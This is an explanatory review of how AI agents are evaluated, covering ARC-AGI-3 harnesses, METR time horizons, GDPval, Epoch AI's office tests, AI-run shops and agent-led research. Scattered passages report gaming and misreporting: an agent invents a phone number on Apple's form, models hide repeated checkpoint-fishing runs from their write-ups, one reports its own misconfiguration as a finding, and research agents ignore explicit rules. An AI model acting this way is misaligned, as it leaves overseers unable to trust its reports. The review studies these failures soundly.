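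OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings it uses in its products. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, replaced the record with a summary when the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Memory had therefore been a large part of the problem, but Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

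### GPT-6 Astra's results

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on a set of unpublished games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that used OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. In one adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The adapter run got the better result and cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. Since 25 of the 135 games are public, the unpublished set contains at most 110, so the run cost at least $171 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers much less, about $12.78 per game attempted before bonuses, although Astra was more efficient than people in moves.

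Astra's notes, written in a shorthand it made up as it went along, help to explain how it played. In a game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a plan to lengthen the mechanism of colour 8 to three units and shorten that of colour 10 to two. Other notes recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and what the player was carrying. ARC Prize has seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact. The shorthand combines ordinary words, numbers and programming symbols, so it isn't a new language. The notes show Astra choosing which features of an unexplained picture to track, which is much of what the spring models failed to do.

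In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a harness called PRO-LONG that let it write and run programs. In a maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. When it met guards, it added a program for combat, and later one to predict the movements of patrols. It also wrote a tool to compare its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together.

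### Model or harness?

OpenAI's launch material gave the 99.9% figure, and many reports compared it with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in July. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to this comparison because Sol was tested with the standard harness, so part of the gain came from the software around the model. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

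TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline goes too far. The scores for both kinds of harness make it possible to separate the two effects, at least roughly:

| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unpublished games | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

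The harness made a large difference to each model, but it can't account for the whole gain. Astra did far better than Sol with the same standard harness, and Sol had reached only 38.3% with memory settings like the adapter's. Even Astra's lower score is above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average human tester, although that estimate is for the public games.

The adapter is the fairer setup for comparing Astra with people, because it contains no information about the games and human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. ARC Prize now reports both scores and says a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard harness.

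Some harnesses supply more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against the moves so far, and plan with it. Without further training, two Anthropic models together reached 99% on the public games, and Sol reached 95.35%. When the first attempt at a game scored below 80, the team reran the game with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, whereas human testers had only one attempt.

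Schema gave the models a method for investigating an unfamiliar game, but not the rules of any particular game. So by July the models could already do most of the necessary reasoning if people told them how to organise it. With the adapter, Astra organised the work itself, which is closer to learning without instructions.

Later models' scores still depend heavily on the harness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

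### Had the models practised on similar games?

Training on similar games could also explain part of the gain, as it probably did for the grid puzzles. Developers have been able to study the public games since March. Games that detect when a player has won are well suited to reinforcement learning, and a company could build thousands of them. The move count would not reveal such training because it starts with the first move of the test. In Chollet's formula, earlier practice lowers measured intelligence, but ARC-AGI-3 has no way to account for it.

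The designers tried to make practice less useful by requiring each game to be unlike existing video games and the rest of the set. They considered two games too similar if they could find a single program that solved both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. A model that had practised on other games might still have learned general habits, such as trying each key once and watching what changes. People who play video games have learned these habits too, so the habits are a weak reason to dismiss the result.

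An open model provides some further evidence. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard while running on one graphics card with no internet access. Its agents try a few moves at a time and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder did not train the model on the test games and attributes the score to many design choices working together. However, one of the selected submissions used a version with extra reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how much related practice helps.

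In the spring, ARC Prize argued in its technical paper that models reason well only in fields where they already have plenty of knowledge and developers can supply exact feedback, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. Astra's results are strong evidence against that view if it had little related practice, but they fit the view quite well if it had practised on thousands of similar games. The games themselves were new to Astra, but outsiders can't tell from the scores how much it had practised on similar ones, and they can't inspect its training data.

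### How open the games are

ARC Prize called Astra's result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it now usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This is good evidence of a real change, because the test's designers had predicted the opposite.

The size of the jump is less informative, since the scoring formula exaggerates late progress. A model that halves its moves from ten times as many as a human needs to five times as many raises its score from 1% to 4%. Halving them from twice as many to the same number raises it from 25% to 100%. Fairly steady improvement could therefore look like almost no progress for a while and then like a sudden breakthrough.

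Even so, the games have what ARC Prize calls "closed-ended mechanics and goals", which is partly why it doesn't call Astra AGI. The designers don't tell the player the rules or the goal, but they have written both into the game. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, nothing changes while the player is thinking, and the game shows when a level is complete. Astra therefore no longer needs to be told the goal, at least in a small world with a definite goal and a clear signal when it is reached.

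Many uninstructed tasks, unlike Astra's games, have no goal set in advance. The person who dislikes their living room has to decide what they want, and they get no signal, such as a new level, when they get it right. A new employee at the café with no instructions might learn the coffee machine much as Astra learns a game, by pressing buttons and watching what happens. Working out what the owner would want done about a rude regular is harder, because the owner may not have decided either.

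The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones. ARC-AGI-3's designers could write the winning condition for every level in advance, but nobody can do that for an idea they haven't had, so new ideas will be difficult to score.

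## Long, messy work with real consequences

Most paid work, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, affects the outside world and is affected by it. Suppliers deliver the wrong milk, customers change their minds, and nobody can unsend an email with the wrong price in it. Such work can also last for weeks, so an early mistake has time to cause others.

Researchers test how well AI does this kind of work either by building benchmarks that imitate it or by giving an agent a real job and watching what happens.

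### How benchmark scores mislead

A benchmark score is useful only if the test has construct validity, meaning it measures the ability people take it to measure. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks can fail at this, making an agent look better or worse at real work than it is.

Scores can overstate an agent's ability because a task defined precisely enough for a benchmark can also be used for training. Suppose a company wants to test how well agents manage a café's bookings. To score thousands of attempts automatically, it has to write out the requests, set the diary's initial contents, and supply a program that checks the diary at the end. Reinforcement learning needs the same things, so a developer can make ten thousand similar cases and train a model on them without seeing the real test. The model's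 score will rise whether or not it could cope with a regular customer who turns up on the wrong day. Harbor, a leading platform for running such tests, is also a platform for reinforcement learning.

A scoring rule may also reward a bad habit. On multiple-choice medical questions, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes answers "I don't know," but the guessing model would be a worse adviser to a doctor.

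Scores can be too low because agents fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) or a button they can't click. Benchmarks also have to be cheap, since each model attempts hundreds of tasks. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a team of agents that wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. It could compile the Linux operating system. At that price, a benchmark of 300 tasks would cost $6 million per model. A benchmark that allowed a few dollars per task would probably have recorded the compiler project as a failure.

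Kapoor and colleagues call the alternative an open-world evaluation, and use five dimensions to distinguish it from a benchmark:

1. The agent deals with live users, services or platforms, not a sealed-off copy of them.
2. The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
3. There is only one task, or so few that researchers can study each closely.
4. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability they are testing.
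5. Researchers judge the agent mainly by reading the record of what it did, not by an average score.

An evaluation doesn't need all five. In Claude Plays Pokémon, an Anthropic model spent weeks playing a children's video game, including about 80 hours stuck in one area. Nothing outside the game was at stake, but the run was a single long task that people followed in detail.

These evaluations are hard to repeat and too small to rank models. They also tend to show the best an agent can do. One success refutes the claim that no machine can do a job, but it doesn't show how often a machine would succeed. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests, but the code it produced was less efficient than what GCC, the standard free compiler, produces with its optimisations turned off. Once the compiler reached around 100,000 lines, the agents' bug fixes began to break working features.

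### An agent publishes an iPhone app

In their own first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the programming. The agent had to set up the certificates that identify an app's developer, prepare screenshots and a description, publish a privacy policy online, complete Apple's questionnaires and deal with its reviewers.

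The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw. The team gave it a virtual Mac, an email address and the accounts it needed, which took about eight hours of human work. They told it that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help.

In about 45 minutes, an AI wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

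People intervened five times. Four of the interventions had nothing to do with the agent's ability. OpenClaw crashed once, Apple doesn't let software approve certain security prompts, and a person had to authorise the final release. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent could no longer find login details that the team had given it. After a team member suggested reusing them, it searched its files and found a stored key that let it continue without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues call this a problem of memory management, not a gap in capability, which is a little generous because the job included keeping track of login details for ten days.

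A more worrying mistake did not affect the outcome. The agent asked for help with the login, but it made up the phone number on Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. The team found this only by reading the logs. They suspect their own instructions encouraged it, because they had told the agent they would count its requests for help. A benchmark that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have recorded a complete success.

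The experiment cost about $1,000. Developing and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Much of the expense came from the setup, because the team had OpenClaw check every five minutes instead of its usual 30. Partway through the wait, without being asked, the agent passed the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

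The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store screenshots have formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have responded to a rejection. Still, it shows that an agent can work through a slow, bureaucratic process in the real world with very little help. The goal was unusually clear, though, since the app would either appear in the store or not.

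A later experiment in the same series gave agents a much vaguer goal, open-ended AI research, and Buntz (2026) reported in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that they failed. Some of their failures would be a problem in any job, not just research. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

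### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposes measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than the person would.

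METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

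OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when it came out in August 2025, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore shortened the tasks by more than four-fifths. The two horizons imply a $k$ of about 0.81, and the resulting curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about one in four eight-hour tasks.

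A model with a 50% overall success rate can still be consistent on individual tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has learned which tasks it can do may therefore find it much more dependable than the average suggests.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. Huxiu gives GPT-6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. It may have attached these figures to the wrong model, since 12 hours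 is also METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. If the figures are right for either model, its horizon is much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%.

The exact figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of METR's tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

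The growth rate of these horizons is better established than their length. METR's original data showed them doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and they have probably grown faster since. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

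Even a steady doubling of time horizons doesn't mean steady progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

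METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues scored them on 16 features of messy tasks, such as irreversible mistakes, changing surroundings, and a goal that is not stated explicitly. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. None of the longer tasks they scored had more than eight features, and they thought writing a good research paper would have at least nine. However, success rates were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

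METR also found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Kapoor and colleagues point to a similar result for SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, where the software's maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass its tests.

The comparison with people also slightly favours AI. The professionals METR timed start with no knowledge of the project, so their times resemble a new contractor's. Someone who had worked on the same software for years would often be faster.

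METR updated its tests in November 2026 in a report titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

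### Office work and freelance projects

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work, covers a much wider range of jobs, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and film editing. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compare a model's result with a person's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the best model did as well as the professional or better in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in 70.9% of them.

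These scores don't measure how much of a job AI can take over. If they did, many offices would have been nearly empty by 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* calls GDPval a good example of a flawed approach to predicting automation, however realistic its tasks. The likely reason, according to a summary of Epoch AI's research on such benchmarks, is that the tasks are too self-contained. A GDPval task comes with a written brief and the necessary files, and the model hands in its work once. An office worker often has to find out who has the right file and whether the client still wants the work.

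In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to GDPval's selection of jobs. They think a benchmark should concentrate on fields where the most advanced models will matter most, such as chip design, and their own benchmark leaves out government and real estate. That may be sensible for comparing expensive models, but GDPval's broader selection is better for testing whether AI can do human work in general.

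Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own office, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background and use the same sort of tools as the staff. Staff then graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. Each task had a list of requirements, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

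*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples. Given many of Epoch's charts to imitate, Fable 5.1 produced one so crowded that it was hard to read. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the blank answers as an important finding about the models. A person might also set the limit too low, but a competent researcher who saw so many blank answers would check the settings.

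In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six models. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The failure on every task in October is less decisive than it sounds. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and that work is now partly automated. If researchers drop each task that AI masters, AI will always fail the remaining tasks, no matter how many it has taken over.

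The worst results come from the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents projects that freelancers have already completed for paying clients, in fields such as animation and architecture. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues summarises the results from 2025. The best agent completed six of 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 completed four. Almost half of the failures were below professional standard, and more than a third were incomplete or malformed. These results predate every model in Epoch's test, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

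### Why the measurements disagree

| Measure | What the model receives | Who judges | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | A self-contained task, mostly in software | Mostly automatic tests | Passing the tests | Opus 4.6 succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks |
| GDPval | A written brief and the necessary files | Professionals who don't know whose work they are judging | Work at least as good as a professional's | GPT-5.2: 70.9% |
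| Epoch AI's tasks | A real assignment, with background to find | Epoch's staff | Meeting every requirement | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each meet 65% of requirements but complete no task |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance brief with its files | Human evaluators | Work that a client would accept | Best agent in 2025: 2.5% |

The models and dates differ, but a single piece of work could also produce all of these impressions. Suppose a café owner commissions a leaflet for the new menu with ten requirements. An agent's leaflet meets eight, but leaves out the allergy warnings and uses last year's logo. On Epoch's scale it scores 80% and fails the task. A client would send it back, so the Remote Labor Index would count it as zero. A GDPval judge might still prefer it to a professional's leaflet with a dull layout. It would also pass an automatic test that checked only page size, spelling and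 prices.

Almost any model will use the café's current logo if the owner attaches it to the request. But if the shared folder has three versions and only the staff know which is current, the model has to notice the problem and ask. A benchmark that supplies the right file doesn't test that part of the job.

Changing the grader alone can change the result. Kapoor and colleagues note that many published GDPval scores come from GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model grades the work. Using a model is cheaper than paying professionals, but it may miss the same faults as the model it is grading.

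So a high score on GDPval and a low one on the Remote Labor Index can both be correct. GDPval can tell more to someone who wants a draft to work from, since a leaflet that needs two corrections still saves most of the work. But anyone who wants to stop checking the work needs a test that requires the whole job to be right. Fletcher and Khan describe an even more demanding test, proposed by Anthropic's Ben Mann, in which an agent does a job and the employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI.

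### Shops run by AI agents

Running a shop combines nearly everything that benchmarks leave out. Customers bargain and sometimes lie, and a bad purchase costs real money. Nobody can accurately predict what will sell, so running a shop doesn't meet one of Simon's conditions for a well-structured problem.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, and dealt with customers by text message, while people did the physical work.

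Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money, and Anthropic's own account, *Project Vend*, describes many bad decisions. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and for a while told customers to send money to an account it had invented. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, so a staff discount made little sense. Claudius agreed and announced it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days.

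Anthropic thought better tools would prevent many of these mistakes. For the second phase, it used newer models, gave the agent a customer database, and showed it what each item had cost. It also made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Kapoor and colleagues report in their survey of open-world evaluations that the shop then made a weekly profit and no longer failed in the same ways.

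The model probably sold below cost at least partly because of its setup, since a human shopkeeper without records of what things cost would make the same mistake. It passed up an $85 profit because it lacked ability or attention, since the customer had stated the offer plainly. But Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

Even after both changes, customers could still talk the agent into giving away stock. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had a similar machine in their newsroom, persuaded it to cut its prices to zero and to buy a PlayStation. A limit in the payment software could prevent some of this, and many shops impose such limits on human staff, though most shop assistants wouldn't give away a games console even without one.

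In 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and asked an AI to make a profit there. Huxiu reports that an AI-run shop in the city, apparently this one, lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without considering the consequences.

The loss of $15,500 a month is weak evidence about AI, because a new shop with rent and wages to pay could lose that much under a human manager too. Nobody ran a similar shop with a person in charge for comparison. The late rent and the careless approval of leave are more informative, because they would be mistakes even in a profitable shop.

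Even these mistakes may have different causes. If the agent forgot about the rent because its harness had dropped an old message, a monthly reminder or an automatic payment would solve the problem. Mistakes about leave are harder to fix this way. A harness can show the agent the staff rota every time someone asks for a day off, but the agent still has to see that Saturday will be busy and be willing to say no.

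## Choosing which question to work on

Andon Labs let its agent decide what to stock and what to charge, but people had already decided that there would be a shop and that it should make a profit. People also chose the task in nearly every other test described so far. Even the famous mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 came from mathematicians.

Solving a problem you are given is different from finding one worth solving. A café owner might ask an agent for the cheapest staff rota that covers every shift. Someone who works there might notice that the café loses lunch customers because the queue blocks the door. No rota will fix that, and the owner can't ask the agent to work on it until someone has noticed it.

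Choosing which question to work on is part of what researchers call research taste. According to *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm*, taste is the judgement that guides a researcher when "an open-ended decision arises without an obvious way to find the right answer". Strategic taste means choosing which problem to work on, and tactical taste means choosing how to approach it.

People often describe strategic taste as the last part of research that will be left to humans. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. A program can reject a bad proof in seconds, but researchers may need ten years to find out whether a question was worth asking, and they rarely learn anything about the questions everyone ignored. Dreyfus's point that some needs become definite only during the work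 also applies here, since people who don't yet know what they want can't tell a machine what a good question would be.

### A definition of open-endedness

A machine that could replace people at choosing questions would have to keep finding new ones, and people would have to be able to learn from the results. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea by defining a system as open-ended for a particular observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer.

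The system produces a sequence of "artifacts", such as theorems, aircraft designs or ways of playing a game. The observer uses the artifacts produced up to time $t$ to predict the one that appears at a later time $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong that prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the system.

The sequence is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is some $T'$ after $T$ with

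$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In other words, if the observer stops watching at time $t$, something even harder to predict always lies further ahead.

The sequence is learnable if, for every $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that watching for longer always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

Mathematics roughly fits both conditions. A mathematician who stopped reading journals in 1950 would find the papers of 1960 somewhat surprising and those of 2000 much more so. One who kept reading until 1990 would find the papers of 2000 less surprising.

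Random noise doesn't fit. Suppose the system repeatedly tosses a coin that the observer knows is fair. The best prediction is always a probability of 0.5 for heads, so under the loss function used to train language models, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, on every toss. The sequence isn't novel, because the millionth toss is no harder to predict than the tenth. It isn't learnable either, because watching a thousand tosses doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues also imagine a television that keeps switching to a new channel at random. Each channel may be a surprise, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict it.

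A game that a program has finished learning also fails. Suppose a program teaches itself noughts and crosses and shows the observer each improved strategy. The observer learns something from every new version until the program plays perfectly. After that, the strategy never changes and the observer predicts it without error. No later version is harder to predict, so the sequence is no longer novel.

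Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might not find them new. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, because its strategies kept surprising experts during training and the experts could learn from them. They don't count language models trained on a fixed set of text, because an observer who had learned everything in that text would eventually stop being surprised. This argument doesn't settle whether today's agents are open-ended, since they can run experiments and obtain information that wasn't in any training data.

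AlphaGo also shows that the definition is only partly about choosing questions. It found new ways to win at Go, but it didn't choose between Go and other problems. The definition also leaves the observer to decide whether a question is worthwhile, because "interesting" means whatever the observer's loss measures. The definition can be used to exclude a machine that produces endless noise, but not to rank two serious research proposals.

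### Research on a question somebody else chose

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. It used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, whose authors wrote out their research questions without hinting at promising approaches. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for.

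For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. Since the authors had set the topic, the exercise mostly tested tactical taste.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, most of the study's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

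The agents ran into trouble when a first idea failed. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in small tests, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

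Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the same faults as the human experts. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. After so many rejections, a researcher with days left would probably have started again.

This is a small study. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to hand in a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. But a second run of the detector question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, produced much the same failures, although that agent overspent early instead of leaving money unused.

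*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test from Epoch AI with a clearer measure of success. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training on text. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

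Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. Epoch put the figure at 15% after accounting for the method's much slower training and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. The method seemed to copy earlier techniques that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described these reruns in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out.

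The comparison is harsh because Epoch chose a technique that had already worked. Nobody counted the human teams that tried to improve on similar methods and failed, so a model could fall far short of SDPO and still do as well as a typical researcher. The models also had problems beyond poor ideas, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 probably had the SDPO paper in their training data and still didn't match its results. Astra did best by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from.

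### Beating researchers at well-defined problems

Agents did far better in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. An alignment failure is model behavior that the developers don't want, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or stating something the model has internally represented as false. The team picked ten of these failures, found small open models that showed them, and had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce them.

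For each failure, the team chose three to five benchmarks and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. Raising a model from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, which multiplies them together and then takes a root, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on a third scored zero. This made it harder to score well by fixing only one symptom.

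Five agents worked on each failure in parallel and shared their findings. They could test a method with about half an hour of training on one GPU, and they tried roughly 150 methods per failure. The best methods reduced all ten failures and worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, all with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

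This wasn't an equal contest, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as one. The human researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. A researcher who could test 150 versions would surely have done better too.

In a second comparison, the team started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. So once people had decided which failure mattered and how to measure it, the agents didn't need an expert to tell them where to begin.

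However, they mostly started from the existing literature. For the tendency to agree with users, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach. This was sensible because the score rewarded any method that worked, new or not. In Epoch's test, a model had to find something new to succeed.

### Judging and choosing questions

To choose a good question, a researcher must tell promising proposals from weak ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The team estimates that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice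 77% of the time.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 scored near 50%, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research. The researchers' own taste was also less settled than the 77% suggests, since their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions and filtering. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculates that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and notes that Fable 5 couldn't search the web, which limited how carefully either could judge the proposals. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different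 questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

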